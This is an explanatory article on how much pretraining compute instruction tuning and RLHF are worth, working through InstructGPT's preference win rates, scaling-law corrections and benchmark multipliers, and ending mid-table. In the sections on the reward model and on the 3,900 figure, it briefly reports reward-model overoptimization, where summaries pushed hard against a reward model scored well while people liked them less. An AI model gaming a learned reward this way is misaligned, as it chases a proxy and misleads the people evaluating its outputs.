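# How much training compute instruction tuning and RLHF are worth

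## What the multiplier means and what is needed to compute it

Developers build a large language model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions) until it predicts well the next token, or word fragment, in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. Tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of data so that it does what users ask. In the models of 2020 to 2022, pretraining used nearly all the compute, yet tuning greatly changed how useful the models were. Researchers have therefore tried to express the value of tuning as a multiplier, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by tuning GPT-3, its 2020 language model. For InstructGPT alone, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson,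 Denain et al., 2023) gives multipliers from 1, meaning no gain, to more than 3,900, depending on the test.

### From continuing text to following instructions

A model that has had only pretraining is a base model. It treats an instruction like any other text and continues it. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, the example "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old". GPT-3 might well carry on with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and further requests of the kind, because on a web page such a line could easily belong to a list of similar lines. InstructGPT's reply, in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Leike was illustrating a tendency rather than reporting an experiment, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues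 (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, print a real case. They asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. (They picked the prompt to make the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

The base model may still have the knowledge to answer. Users of GPT-3 learned to write prompts for which the answer was the natural continuation, for instance by putting solved examples before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, distinguishes zero-shot tests, in which the model gets an instruction in words and no solved examples, from few-shot tests, in which it gets as many examples as fit into its input, typically 10 to 100. Neither changes the model's parameters. On TriviaQA,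 a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Even a single base model therefore has more than one "untuned" score, and a multiplier depends on which one the estimator uses.

Instruction tuning is further supervised training on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now in text where a good answer always follows the request. FLAN and T0, two projects of 2021, took their pairs from public collections of language tasks. OpenAI paid people to write them, and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues describe the whole procedure as three steps:

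1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, many of them submitted by OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 such prompts with their answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. On these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r.
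3. The SFT model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the SFT model's parameters towards higher scores.

The reward model's number has an exact meaning. The researchers fitted it so that, for two responses A and B to one prompt,

P(a labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two responses have equal rewards, labelers should be equally likely to prefer either one. If A's reward is one unit higher, they should prefer A about 73% of the time. The reward model only approximates the labelers' preferences, so a model optimized too strongly against it will produce responses that score well but read badly. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for diverging from the SFT model. A variant, PPO-ptx, also mixes in some of the original pretraining text to limit the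 performance lost on other tasks during tuning (the "alignment tax"). Unless qualified, "InstructGPT" refers to PPO-ptx.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves little room for teaching anything new. If that is right, tuning is mostly elicitation, getting a model to show what it can already do, whereas more pretraining adds knowledge and skill. A multiplier expresses the gain from tuning as an equivalent amount of pretraining compute on one test. It doesn't show that the small tuned model can replace the large untuned one on other tasks, and Davidson and colleagues give the same caution about their own figures.

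### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. For models of the GPT type the standard approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out. To process one token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

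C ≈ 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ operations, using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. They also express this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model took 2.38 × 10²¹ operations. All models in the family were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters. For these two models the ratio is 132, which papers tend to round to 130 or "over 100".

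The formula leaves out the attention operation, which relates each token to earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open coding model, derives the missing term as 6SdL per token, where S is the length of the text, d is the width of the network and L is its number of layers. With GPT-3's dimensions, this term adds about 1.4% to the compute of the largest model and nearly 8% to that of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which lowers the ratio between them from 132 to about 125. This correction is hardly worth making because the other uncertainties in a multiplier are much larger.

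### The compute-equivalent gain

The multiplier now has a standard name, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), and a definition in four steps from Davidson and colleagues:

1. Measure the performance p of an untuned model whose training used compute C. The training should be compute-optimal, meaning that no cheaper run would have reached p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute C and the tuning.
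3. Estimate C′, the compute that an untuned model would need in order to reach p*, again with optimal training.
4. The CEG is C′/C.

The last line depends on p* and on the curve that relates untuned performance to compute. The untuned score p is one point on that curve but does not appear in the line itself. As an invented example, suppose the untuned and tuned models score as follows on some benchmark.

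| Pretraining compute | Untuned score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 30% | 37% |
| 10²² | 40% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 63% |

Every tenfold increase in compute gives the untuned model 10 points. At 10²¹ tuning gives it 7 points. Untuned, the model would need 0.7 of a tenfold step to gain those 7 points, so C′ = 10^21.7 ≈ 5 × 10²¹, and the CEG is 5. In general, when the untuned scores lie on a straight line against the logarithm of compute,

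CEG = 10^(g/s),

with g the gain from tuning and s the points that a tenfold increase in compute would bring.

The slope s is the first thing to check in any published multiplier because it is in the exponent. If tuning still adds 7 points but the untuned model improves by only 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, the CEG rises from 5 to about 3,200, even though the gain from tuning is the same. If more compute does not help at all, no finite CEG exists. Davidson and colleagues list this pitfall of their measure, noting that a high CEG may reflect a test on which extra pretraining is ineffective. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret without the untuned curve, or at least s.

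### Lower bounds and fitted estimates

Step 3 asks for a model that usually nobody has trained. Estimators get around this in two ways.

The safer way is to look for a small tuned model that beats a large untuned one. If untuned performance rises with compute, an untuned model would need more compute than the large model used to match the small tuned one, so the CEG exceeds the ratio of the two models' compute. In the example, suppose that the only other untuned model used 3 × 10²¹ operations. It would score about 34.8%, and the tuned model scores 37%, so the CEG is above 3, which is consistent with the true value of 5. This kind of bound can't exceed the ratio of compute between the largest untuned model available and the tuned model. When a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model beats the 175-billion GPT-3, the result is "above 130" regardless of the margin. Several of the bounds in the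 survey by Davidson and colleagues are also ratios of two model sizes. The survey kept the highest ratio from each benchmark unless there was a specific reason to reject it.

The other way is to fit a curve to the untuned scores at three or more sizes and read off where it reaches p*. This gives a point estimate with no cap, but outside the range of the data the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Davidson and colleagues tried it on Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model tuned on scientific papers. On MATH, a hard mathematics benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which gives a lower bound of 67. The fitted line gave a CEG of 1,700, or 1,200,000 with majority voting (the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer). They say some of these estimates seem implausibly high and suspect the straight-line fit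 is the cause. On two easier benchmarks, the tuned 62-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the largest PaLM, so they only had to interpolate, and the CEG was 5 on both. A fitted estimate is therefore most trustworthy when C′ lies within the range of models tested, which is worth checking.

### Compute added or compute saved

The definition above holds a model's compute fixed and measures how much more compute would match the gain from tuning. Davidson and colleagues consider it equally valid to hold an untuned model's performance fixed and measure the factor by which tuning would let a developer cut the compute. In the table, an untuned model at 10²² scores 40%. Tuning raises its score to 50%, which an untuned model reaches at 10²³, so under the first definition tuning is worth a factor of 10. Under the second, the tuned model only has to match the untuned score of 40%. It scores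 37% at 10²¹ and gains 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches 40% at about 1.7 × 10²¹, which cuts the compute by a factor of 5.9.

Both numbers measure the horizontal distance between the two curves, one at a score of 50% and the other at 40%. They would be equal if that distance were constant, but they differ here because the tuning helps larger models more. If it helped smaller models more, the compute saved would be the larger number. The distinction hardly matters for a lower bound from one pair of models, because the same ratio bounds both the compute added for the small model and the compute saved relative to the large one. It becomes important when someone applies a multiplier measured at one scale to a different scale.

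*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives some reason to expect curves that spread apart. It rejects the usual assumption that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute by the same factor at every scale, because progress so far has largely favoured large scales. That evidence concerns AI algorithms generally, so it makes a constant multiplier for tuning doubtful but doesn't establish whether the multiplier rises or falls with scale.

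### Two kinds of measurement, and the published claims

The definition doesn't specify how to measure performance, and researchers have measured tuned models in two quite different ways. One is preference, where people choose between different models' responses to the same prompt. The results are summarized as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed opponent. Ouyang and colleagues used their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the opponent. The other is a benchmark score, such as the percentage of correct answers on a public set of questions. The two measures also cover different tasks. Labelers classified about 57% of the customer prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering, the main tasks in public benchmarks. Each measure has its own g and s, so the two need not give the same multiplier.

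Ouyang and colleagues reported that labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness on their customers' prompts more than a hundredfold increase in model size. Work on public task collections, including FLAN and T0, found that instruction tuning raises scores on types of task absent from the tuning data. Davidson and colleagues used the InstructGPT results to estimate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 3,900 for instruction following and above 130 on some language benchmarks, but found no gain on many others. For comparison, most of the techniques in their survey had a CEG above 5, and the research organisation Epoch AI, in a web summary of the survey, puts the typical range at 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks.

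The 3,900 is far outside that range, and it comes from multiplying one factor for supervised fine-tuning by another for RLHF. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspect that combined techniques usually yield less than the product of their separate gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested whether gains multiply for improvements to pretraining, and found a combined efficiency gain of 7.9 where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Tuning may behave differently, but a multiplier calculated this way needs a direct measurement of the combined gain before anyone relies on it.

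## Computing the multiplier from human preferences: the InstructGPT result

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI had compared the effects of human feedback and model size on a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts. The dataset contained about 123,000 posts, each with a 24-to-48-token summary by its writer. The supervised models learned to imitate those summaries. The feedback models received further training on labelers' comparisons of summaries, using the same reward-model and PPO steps that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT.

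Labelers compared each model's summaries with those the posts' writers wrote. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times its size. Feedback therefore improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did, although the greater length of the feedback models' summaries explains about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters.

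This factor of 10 is a lower bound on what feedback adds to supervised tuning. It is not a compute-equivalent gain over a base model, because the larger model had supervised tuning too. The supervised curve may also be nearly flat in this region. A model that imitated the Reddit writers perfectly would win about half its comparisons with them, so more compute might never have brought the supervised models from 43% to 61%. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the cause is that supervised training rewards a model for imitating poor demonstrations as well as good ones. A fairer baseline would have been a model trained on high-quality demonstrations that took the labelers as much effort as the comparisons did, but collecting those demonstrations would have taken too much time and money.

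### Prompts and labelers

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Customers typed their prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where they were using an early InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 per customer. They assigned each customer's prompts entirely to training, validation or testing, so the 3,196 test prompts all come from customers who do not appear in the training data.

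The early model needed instructions to learn from, and customers seldom sent any to plain GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several solved examples, and others were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to the models. Prompts written by labelers still make up most of the demonstration data.

| Training data | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total |
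|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings (reward model) | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Prompts for PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote 11% of the prompts used for demonstrations, 80% of those used for rankings and all of those used for PPO. The test prompts also come from customers. Part of RLHF's apparent advantage over SFT may therefore come from training on prompts more like the test prompts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The number of demonstrations also overstates their variety, because the researchers made several training items from one instruction by swapping its solved examples. Each ranking gives several pairs to learn from, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine, so the rankings contain more information than a count of them would indicate.

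OpenAI hired the roughly 40 labelers through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. It selected them with a screening test, partly for how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data but were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the evaluation measures slightly different preferences from those the models were trained on. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money, most comparisons went to only one labeler.

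### The win rates

The researchers compared five versions of GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3B, 6B and 175B): plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in front of the customer's request, SFT, PPO and PPO-ptx. The fixed opponent, the 175B SFT model, performed near the middle of the range. A much stronger or weaker opponent would have pushed the win rates towards 0% or 100%, where differences between models are hard to see.

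Plain GPT-3 did worst. The few-shot prompt improved it considerably, SFT did better than the prompt, and PPO did better than SFT. Mixing pretraining text into PPO made little difference to the labelers' preferences. The 1.3B InstructGPT model beat 175B GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt, so the multiplier's lower bound of 130 also holds against that stronger baseline.

Ouyang and colleagues show the win rates for each model size only in a chart, but they give some figures for the 175B models in the text. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4 points), with 95% confidence intervals.

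The labelers who judged these models had also produced the training data, so they might have favored InstructGPT because it had learned their own preferences. To check, OpenAI hired a second group through the same two channels, without the screening test, and used none of its work for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. OpenAI also divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of the held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on, so they evidently overfit only slightly to individual labelers. But the second group came from the same labor pool as the first, so its agreement is weak evidence about users in general.

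Prompts meant for InstructGPT could also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. One example in the paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", whereas a typical GPT-3 prompt was "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." The researchers repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. The results did not change significantly, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This check matters more for estimating the multiplier than the one on labelers, because a handicapped baseline directly inflates the multiplier.

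### From win rates to rating points

Win rates are awkward to add and subtract. A model needs to improve far more to go from 89% to 99% than from 50% to 60%. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single rating R such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

Solving for the gap between two ratings gives

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)),

where p is A's win rate against B. This is the reward model's formula on the scale of chess ratings, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 points. For InstructGPT against plain GPT-3, p/(1 − p) is 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 and the gap is 301 points. Against GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt it is 0.71/0.29 = 2.45, or 156 points.

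If ratings can be subtracted, the prompt was worth about 146 points and closed 48% of the gap without any training. In the worst case for errors in both win rates, the share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly two thirds. Two of the researchers spent only an hour each looking for good prompts, and the team kept the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest, so even this "untuned" baseline benefited slightly from human feedback.

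Subtracting ratings assumes that one number per model accounts for every comparison, which can be tested with other figures from Ouyang and colleagues. They tuned two more copies of 175B GPT-3, one on the public FLAN collection and one on the public T0 collection, and compared each with SFT and InstructGPT.

| 175B model | Win rate against SFT | InstructGPT's lead, via SFT | InstructGPT's lead, measured directly |
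|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% (+176 points) | – | – |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 29.8% (−149) | 325 points (87% wins) | 220 points (78% wins) |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 26.8% (−175) | 351 points (88% wins) | 230 points (79% wins) |

The ratings aren't additive. Estimating InstructGPT's lead indirectly, through SFT, overstates it by about half in both cases, which is more than the stated sampling errors can explain. A likely reason is that labelers care about several qualities at once, and different pairs of models differ in different qualities.

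The same difficulty affects the value of SFT. InstructGPT leads prompted GPT-3 by 156 points and SFT by 176, which would put SFT slightly below the prompted model. In direct comparisons, however, SFT came out ahead of the prompted model. The error ranges overlap, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that SFT's advantage over a good prompt is modest at 175B.

Turning rating points into a multiplier requires the slope s from the formula CEG = 10^(g/s), here the number of points an untuned model would gain from ten times the pretraining compute. Without printed win rates by size the slope is uncertain, but the calculation can run backwards from a claimed multiplier to the slope it needs. For InstructGPT's 156-point lead over prompted GPT-3:

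| If a base model beats one with a tenth of its compute in | Slope s | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| 56% of comparisons | 43 points | 3,900 |
| 60% of comparisons | 74 points | 130 |
| 70% of comparisons | 147 points | 11 |

The multiplier changes thirtyfold when the larger base model's win rate changes by a few percentage points. A multiplier in the thousands implies that labelers hardly notice a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

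### Where the 3,900 comes from

Davidson and colleagues worked from the chart of win rates, one technique at a time. Adding a prompt improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Moving from prompting to SFT helped more than a 30-fold increase, and moving from SFT to RLHF helped more than a 130-fold increase. They multiplied the last two factors to get 30 × 130 = 3,900, which makes prompted GPT-3 the baseline. The factors are rounded ratios of the model sizes OpenAI had trained, in billions of parameters: 175/6 ≈ 29 and 175/1.3 ≈ 135.

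Each factor is a lower bound at one scale. Following the 1.3B model shows what multiplying them assumes:

1. With RLHF, the 1.3B model beats the 175B SFT model. This is the factor of 130.
2. With SFT, the 6B model beats prompted 175B GPT-3. This is the factor of 30.
3. To join the two, the 175B SFT model would have to beat a prompted base model 30 times its own size, with 5.25 trillion parameters.

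Nobody has tested the third step, since OpenAI never trained a GPT-3 of that size. The step holds only if SFT is worth as large a factor at 175B as at 6B, and the direct comparisons above give some reason to doubt that. Davidson and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that they avoid extrapolating gains to larger models, but this product depends on such an extrapolation. By the same reasoning, the combined gain from prompting, SFT and RLHF over plain GPT-3 would be 130 × 30 × 130, or about 507,000. They do not publish that number.

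The arithmetic is also inconsistent. The main text multiplies 30 by 130 to get 3,900, but a footnote to this passage multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520. Davidson and colleagues do not explain the 4. It is close to the size ratio of the two smaller models (6/1.3 ≈ 4.6), so it may be left over from a more cautious reading of the chart, though that is a guess. The SFT step is worth checking against the chart before citing the 3,900.

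Davidson and colleagues themselves call the preference metric "overly optimistic" because the reinforcement learning optimized for labeler preference. The training and test prompts also came from the same source, and largely the same people judged both. Even the SFT models benefited, because the researchers chose the final versions by their reward-model scores. A multiplier from this test therefore compares tuning aimed at the test with pretraining, which was aimed at predicting web text. On most public benchmarks, the same tuning brought little or no gain.

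Despite this caveat, InstructGPT's gain on this kind of request is real, because people judged the final outputs and preferred them. The objection is to treating it as a gain in general ability. The human judgments matter because a model can score well on its reward model while producing outputs people don't like. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by optimizing summaries increasingly hard against an early reward model. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, then worse, until the reward model's scores and human preferences were negatively correlated.

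Without the multiplication, the preference data support the direct bound of 130 against prompted GPT-3. That bound counts only the pretraining compute of the two models compared, and leaves out the 6B reward model used to train the smaller one.

### Correcting for undertraining

The bound also depends on how OpenAI trained GPT-3. The compute-equivalent gain assumes compute-optimal training, but OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens. That is about 230 tokens per parameter for the 1.3B model and 1.7 for the 175B model, whereas *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) concluded that around 20 is best. A smaller model trained on more data could therefore have matched the 175B model with less compute. Davidson and colleagues describe the same bias in their estimates from Google's PaLM models, where an undertrained large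 model inflates the multiplier. They note that an overtrained small model lowers it.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with N parameters and D training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. Their coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the two GPT-3 models this gives

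- 175B: L = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002
- 1.3B: L = 1.69 + 0.324 + 0.251 = 2.265

In the large model, the shortage of data adds four times as much to the loss as the shortage of parameters. The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute minimizes 6ND with L held fixed, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. For the 175B model, this gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens, which take 1.06 × 10²³ operations, a third of what GPT-3 used. For the 1.3B model, it gives 2.5 billion parameters and 133 billion tokens, which take 2.0 × 10²¹ operations, about 15% less than the original. The ratio of the large model's compute to the small model's falls from 135 to 53.

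This correction is less reliable than it looks. The formula gives an optimum of 79 tokens per parameter for the larger match, far from the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend on other grounds. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from the original charts and found that the published coefficients fit them poorly. Their own fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It gives an optimum of 19 tokens per parameter for the same case, close to the recommended 20, and a very different ratio.

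| | 1.3B model | 175B model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute actually used (6ND) | 2.34 × 10²¹ | 3.15 × 10²³ | 135 |
| Least compute for equal loss, Hoffmann coefficients | 1.99 × 10²¹ | 1.06 × 10²³ | 53 |
| Least compute for equal loss, Besiroglu coefficients | 1.43 × 10²¹ | 1.92 × 10²³ | 134 |

With the second set of coefficients, the large model's training still wasted compute, but the small model's training wasted about the same proportion by running too long, so the two errors cancel. The choice of coefficients therefore matters more than the correction, and the newer fit is more credible. Readers can leave the direct bound at 130 or, more cautiously, take it as "above 50". The correction also applies to each factor in the product of 3,900, reducing the product to about 520 with the Hoffmann coefficients (coincidentally the figure in the footnote) and about 2,500 with the others.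 The third step remains untested in both cases.

Both corrected ratios assume that formulas fitted to another company's models and text hold for GPT-3, that tuning would have helped a compute-optimal small model as much as it helped the actual one, and that labelers would like two base models equally well if their pretraining losses were equal. The last assumption is the weakest, because following an instruction is a different task from predicting web text. In the GPT-3 family, larger models gained more from solved examples in the prompt, so a 15-billion-parameter model with the same loss as GPT-3 might make poorer use of the few-shot prompt. It would then need more compute than the formula predicts before labelers liked it as much as GPT-3, and the true ratio would be higher than the corrected one.

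## Computing the multiplier from benchmark scores: the same models

Ouyang and colleagues also reported public benchmark scores for every model at every size, which fills the main gap in the preference data. The scores of plain GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters give the slope s, the improvement a base model gets from ten times the compute, so anyone can compute a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for each benchmark. Most of the results are close to or below 1, although labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with over 130 times its compute.

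Eight of the benchmarks test ordinary language skills:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short text | 10,042 | Multiple choice |
| SST | Label a snippet of text positive or negative | 872 | Multiple choice |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage | 277 | Multiple choice |
| WSC | Name the noun that a pronoun refers to | 104 | Written answer |
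| QuAC | Answer a series of questions about a passage | 7,306 | Written answer, F1 |
| SQuADv2 | Answer a question from a passage, or reply that the answer isn't there | 11,873 | Written answer, F1 |
| DROP | Answer a question that requires comparing or counting things in a passage | 9,536 | Written answer, F1 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | 1,500 | Written answer, BLEU |

In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest average probability per token as its answer. In the other tests, the model wrote an answer, which they cut off at the first line break and compared with a target. F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with the target's wording, on a scale of 0 to 100. The few-shot versions add 15 solved examples, except in the reading tests, where they add two to four further passages with questions and answers.

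### One multiplier worked in full

On HellaSwag, zero-shot, the three sizes of GPT-3 score 54.9%, 67.3% and 78.1%. The 175B InstructGPT scores 80.7%. With the ratio of parameters again standing for the ratio of compute, the slope between 6B and 175B is

s = (78.1 − 67.3) / log₁₀(175/6) = 10.8 / 1.465 = 7.4 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Tuning added g = 80.7 − 78.1 = 2.6 points, so

CEG = 10^(2.6/7.4) ≈ 2.2.

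An untuned GPT-3 would have needed a little over twice the compute to match InstructGPT here. The tuned score is higher than any base score, so this estimate extends the line slightly beyond the data. The slope between the smallest and largest models is steeper, at 10.9 points, and gives a CEG of 1.7. The 6B InstructGPT also has a CEG of 1.7, and that estimate requires no extension because the model's score of 69.0% falls between two base scores. A CEG of about 2 is a reasonable summary of these results.

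Sampling error matters too. With 10,042 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the difference between two scores about 0.57. In general, an error of σ in the gain multiplies or divides the CEG by 10^(σ/s), which here is a factor of 1.2. The 95% range runs from 1.6 to 3.2. (This treats the two scores as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so the true range is probably narrower.)

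When tuning lowers a score, the same method gives a multiplier below 1. On zero-shot SQuADv2, GPT-3 scores 58.66 at 6B and 64.30 at 175B, while the 175B InstructGPT scores 59.85, which is 21% of the way from the 6B score to the 175B score. On a logarithmic scale, 21% of the way from 6B to 175B is about 12 billion parameters, and 12/175 ≈ 0.07. On this test, InstructGPT performs like a base model trained with 7% as much pretraining compute.

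### The multipliers for seven benchmarks

The next table shows the same calculation for the smallest and largest InstructGPT models, comparing tuned and untuned models in the same prompt format. An asterisk marks values that required extending the line above 175B. OpenAI did not test a base model smaller than 1.3B, so where tuning lowered the 1.3B model's score, the table lists the multiplier as "below 1".

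| Benchmark | 1.3B, zero-shot | 1.3B, few-shot | 175B, zero-shot | 175B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.04 | 1.1 | 2.2* | 2.4* |
| SST | 48 | below 1 | 1.02* | 0.24 |
| WSC | 29 | 3.7 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| QuAC | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.48 | 4.5* |
| SQuADv2 | below 1 | below 1 | 0.07 | 1.1* |
| DROP | below 1 | below 1 | below 0.0074 | 0.29 |
| French to English | below 1 | below 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

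Of the 28 values, 16 are below 1 and only two are above 5. The median for the 175B model is 0.48 zero-shot and 0.79 few-shot. The lowest value is for zero-shot DROP, where tuning lowered the 175B model's score from 27.53 to 15.23. The 1.3B base model scores higher, at 17.68, with 1/135 of the compute, so the CEG is below 0.0074.

Davidson and colleagues summarize these results as "no gain on many NLP benchmarks" (NLP is natural language processing). That is accurate, but a reader who converts "no gain" to a number will write 1, and several of the true values are far lower. Rounding losses up to 1 biases any average upward. The geometric mean of a set of CEGs rounded this way can't be below 1, whatever effect the tuning had. The table should therefore record losses as fractions below 1.

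Some of the entries are mostly noise. WSC has 104 questions, and the 175B InstructGPT got one fewer right than GPT-3 (76 against 77), which lowers the CEG from 1 to 0.75. A change of one standard error in the score on this test multiplies or divides the CEG by about 7. The CEG of 29 for the 1.3B model comes from a difference of 13 questions, and at 6B, which the table leaves out, the CEG on the same test is 0.34. On few-shot SST at 175B, both models are right about 94% of the time. The base score rises by only 1.4 points from 6B to 175B, and a curve this flat exaggerates both gains and losses, so a five-question loss out of 872 gives a CEG of 0.24.

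RTE is missing from the table because it has no sensible CEG. Tuning raised the 175B model's score from 56.3% to 66.8% zero-shot and from 61.4% to 76.5% few-shot, the largest gains at that size on any of the eight benchmarks. But untuned GPT-3 scores higher at 6B than at 175B in both formats, so we can't say that more compute improves the score. The drop could be chance, since RTE has only 277 questions. A line through the smallest and largest models does slope upwards, but it gives a zero-shot CEG of over a million, which isn't credible enough to publish.

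### How the prompt format changes the result

The 48 on SST is the largest multiplier in the table. The untuned 1.3B GPT-3 labels 59.2% of the snippets correctly, not much better than guessing between two labels. InstructGPT at the same size gets 81.2%, which lies between the base scores at 6B (61.6%) and 175B (89.8%) and corresponds to an untuned model of about 63 billion parameters. With 15 solved examples in the prompt, however, the gain disappears, and the untuned model gets 84.2% to InstructGPT's 83.8%. Evidently the small base model could already classify sentiment and only needed examples to show what kind of answer to give.

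The SFT model keeps some of its advantage when the prompt includes examples. At 1.3B it scores 87.3% zero-shot and 90.9% few-shot, which correspond to CEGs of about 100 and 3. The zero-shot figure alone would therefore overstate the few-shot gain about thirtyfold.

The zero-shot format can also make tuning look worse. On SQuADv2 at 175B, the CEG is 0.07 zero-shot and 1.1 few-shot. The scoring method probably explains much of this. At 175B, tuning lowers zero-shot scores on all five tests with written answers but on none of the three multiple-choice tests. The expected answer on DROP is a phrase such as "25 to 44". If a model replies with a nine-word sentence that contains those three words, its F1 is 2 × 3/(9 + 3) = 0.5, or half marks for a correct answer. A model tuned to be a helpful assistant is likely to write such sentences until examples show that a short phrase is enough. Ouyang and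 colleagues don't report checking the outputs for this, so it is a guess, but it fits the DROP results, where examples raise the tuned 175B model's score from 15.23 to 33.34, close to GPT-3's 35.27.

Even with 15 translated sentence pairs in the prompt, the 175B InstructGPT scores 36.76 in French-to-English translation against GPT-3's 39.93, for a CEG of 0.09, so format can't explain everything. The tuning data were more than 96% English, and the model may have lost some of its French. Anyone estimating the multiplier should run both formats and report both results, because the difference between them indicates how much of a gain or loss comes from knowing what kind of answer the test requires.

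### The three benchmarks behind "above 130"

Davidson and colleagues base their benchmark CEG of "above 130" on CNN/DM, TLDR and TruthfulQA. They write that the 1.3B InstructGPT outperforms the 175B GPT-3 on all three.

CNN/DM and TLDR test summarization, the first with 2,354 news articles and the second with 2,500 Reddit posts. The model's summary gets a ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of its wording appears in the same order in a reference summary. These are the scores:

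| | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
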